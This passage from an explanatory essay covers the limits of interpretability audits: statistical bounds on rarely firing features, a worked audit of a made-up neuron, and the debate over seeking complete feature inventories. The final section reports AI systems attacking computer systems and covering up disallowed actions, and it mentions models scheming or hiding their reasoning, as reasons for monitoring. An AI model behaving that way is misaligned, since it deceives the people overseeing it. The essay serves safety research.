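The number of features may also grow with the network. Cammarata trained versions of an image classifier across a 300-fold range of sizes. A small version might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had separate neurons for specific cars. If features generally divide this way, a width based on a small network's features would be too narrow for a larger version of that network.

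### Features that never fire in the sample

Any upper limit on the number of features has to allow for features too rare to appear in the sample. If a feature fires with probability p, the chance that it never fires in n independent inputs is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np) when p is small. This chance falls to 5 percent when np is about 3. So if a feature never appears, the 95 percent upper limit on its firing rate is about 3/n, which is 0.03 percent after 10,000 inputs.

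This limit applies to one feature named in advance. For the limits on 1,000 named features to all hold at once with 95 percent confidence, each must rise to about 10/n. The calculation also assumes that the researcher would notice the feature whenever it fired. If they would recognise only half of its activations, the limit for a single feature doubles from 3/n to 6/n. If the feature moves the neuron by much less than σ, nobody could notice it from one activation, and its absence from the results puts no limit on its rate.

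Words from the same document aren't independent, which can make the limit much weaker. Suppose a sample contains a million words from 1,000 documents, and a feature tends to fire throughout any document on its subject. Treating the words as independent gives a limit of 0.0003 percent. But the sample has only 1,000 independent chances to include the subject, so the limit on the share of documents about that subject is 0.3 percent.

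The limit also applies only to the kind of text sampled. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that one purpose of interpretability is to anticipate problems in situations that training didn't cover. A feature that is absent from ordinary web text could fire constantly in such a situation.

Researchers can write text to search for rare features instead of waiting for them to appear in a corpus. Tigges and colleagues used descriptions of neurons to write text that activated those neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This is an efficient way to test for a suspected feature, but it can't rule out features that nobody suspects.

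### A worked audit

A made-up neuron shows what an audit can recover when the true M is known. The neuron receives 40 on-off features, and each cluster of its activations has a standard deviation σ of 1:

| Features | Weight of each | Share of inputs on which each fires |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 1% |
| 1 | 10 | 1% |
| 1 | −8 | 0.001% |
| 36 | 0.2 | 20% |

The four strong features never fire together. The 36 weak ones fire independently and, with normal noise, produce the spread within each cluster. The neuron is one of 400 in its layer, and each has its own 40 features with the same weights and firing rates. The auditor doesn't know any of this. The results below are typical outcomes calculated from the neuron's distribution, not from a single simulated sample.

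1. **Choose the inputs.** The auditor takes one word from each of n documents on varied subjects, so that the inputs are close to independent, and records the neuron's value before its activation function.

2. **Compare with a single component.** The auditor fits one normal component and then two, and compares them with the split-data likelihood test. With 10,000 inputs, the full mixture raises the log-likelihood on the test half by about 1,700, and the test requires a rise of only 3.

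3. **Add components.** The auditor repeats the test with more components, all with a common standard deviation. With 10,000 inputs, it stops at three, at about 0, 6 and 10.

4. **Repeat with random directions.** The auditor projects the layer's activation vectors onto random directions and runs the same test. A strong feature's typical weight on such a direction is a twentieth of its weight on its own neuron, because √400 is 20. With 10,000 inputs, the test finds only one component.

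5. **Vary the sample size.** The table shows the typical result for each n. The last column uses the limit of 2^M levels for M additive on-off features, which holds whatever their pattern of firing together.

| Inputs | Average firings of the rare feature | Components on the neuron | Components on a random direction | Lower bound on M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | Usually 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
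| 100,000 | 1 | Usually 3 | 1 or 2 | 2 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 |

With a million inputs, the audit finds two more components. One is the rare feature's cluster at −8. The other lies about 0.7σ above the largest component and doesn't correspond to any feature, but corrects for a slight skew that the 36 weak features produce together. Random directions also acquire extra components because their distributions aren't exactly normal. At this sample size, the positions of the components are therefore more informative than their number. The neuron's clusters at −8, 6 and 10 are clearly separate, while the extra components on a random direction overlap heavily with the main one.

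From 10,000 inputs, the auditor could report with 95 percent confidence that the neuron receives at least two on-off features on text of this kind, assuming its components are normal and have the same width. This lower bound is correct but far below the real number, 40. More data wouldn't separate the two features with weight 6. Reading the inputs in their shared cluster might separate them, if those inputs were about clearly different subjects.

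Stronger assumptions give higher bounds, but they can be wrong. If the auditor assumes that no two features ever fire together, five components imply at least four features. That happens to be true here. But a neuron with only three strong features and slightly skewed noise could also produce five components, and the bound of four would then be false.

### Whether to seek a complete inventory

An audit of this kind can't put an upper limit on the number of features. The argument that a complete list of features could show that a model will never deceive depends on having that limit. Researchers disagree about whether to keep working towards such a list.

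Two leading teams have moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team described its shift to a "pragmatic" approach, which *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., 2025) defines as working directly on problems that matter for making advanced AI go well. A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic. The Anthropic team had long aimed to understand networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable components, but now favours work that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

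Lindsey's reasons are mainly about urgency. AI systems have already attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions, and investigators need to find out why. Models are also getting better at solving problems without writing down their reasoning, so reading their output may reveal less. Inspecting internal activity can help with both problems without a full list of features. For example, an investigator who wants to know whether a model recognised an action as forbidden only needs a reliable measurement of that recognition.

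Cammarata objects to inventories for a different reason, arguing that researchers should study a network's own neurons and circuits instead of listing hypothesised features and trying to extract them all. On this view, much apparent polysemanticity comes from neurons whose meaning expands step by step. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself". Counting these as three features would miss the connection between them.

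*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a personal essay by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, argues for fully understanding models, partly because a method is more likely to keep working on future models if researchers understand why it works. Full understanding could also distinguish between explanations that predict the same outward behaviour, for example that a model is scheming or that it isn't. The essay cites progress on small models. In 2022, researchers needed more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, to explain a simple behaviour. In newer models with sparse connections, they can explain similar behaviours with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But according to the essay, every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests of understanding.

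A critical reply to the essay argues that people cannot fully understand AI systems, because the systems contain more detail than a person can hold. Even answering one question perfectly would require showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the system changes the answer. Putting an upper limit on M is difficult for the same reason. The critic still supports much of the research because it may produce useful tools.

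*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) pursues exhaustive decomposition by splitting a network's parameters, instead of its activations, into components. Earlier methods of this kind have recovered the known mechanisms of toy models, including some that work on features in superposition. Each input should need as few components as possible, and removing any combination of the others should leave the output almost unchanged. This is a stricter test than good reconstruction, because removing a component that was wrongly judged unnecessary should cause errors. Those errors appear only on inputs where the component matters, though, so a mechanism that never operates during testing can still be missed.

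Barez and colleagues treat the pragmatic and ambitious approaches as research orientations with different goals, and list false confidence from partial understanding among the risks of interpretability. A researcher who reports "we found three features" as "the neuron has three features" makes that mistake. A monitor for one known behaviour can be useful even if the list of features is incomplete, as long as nobody treats the absence of an alert as evidence that the model has no other dangerous behaviours.
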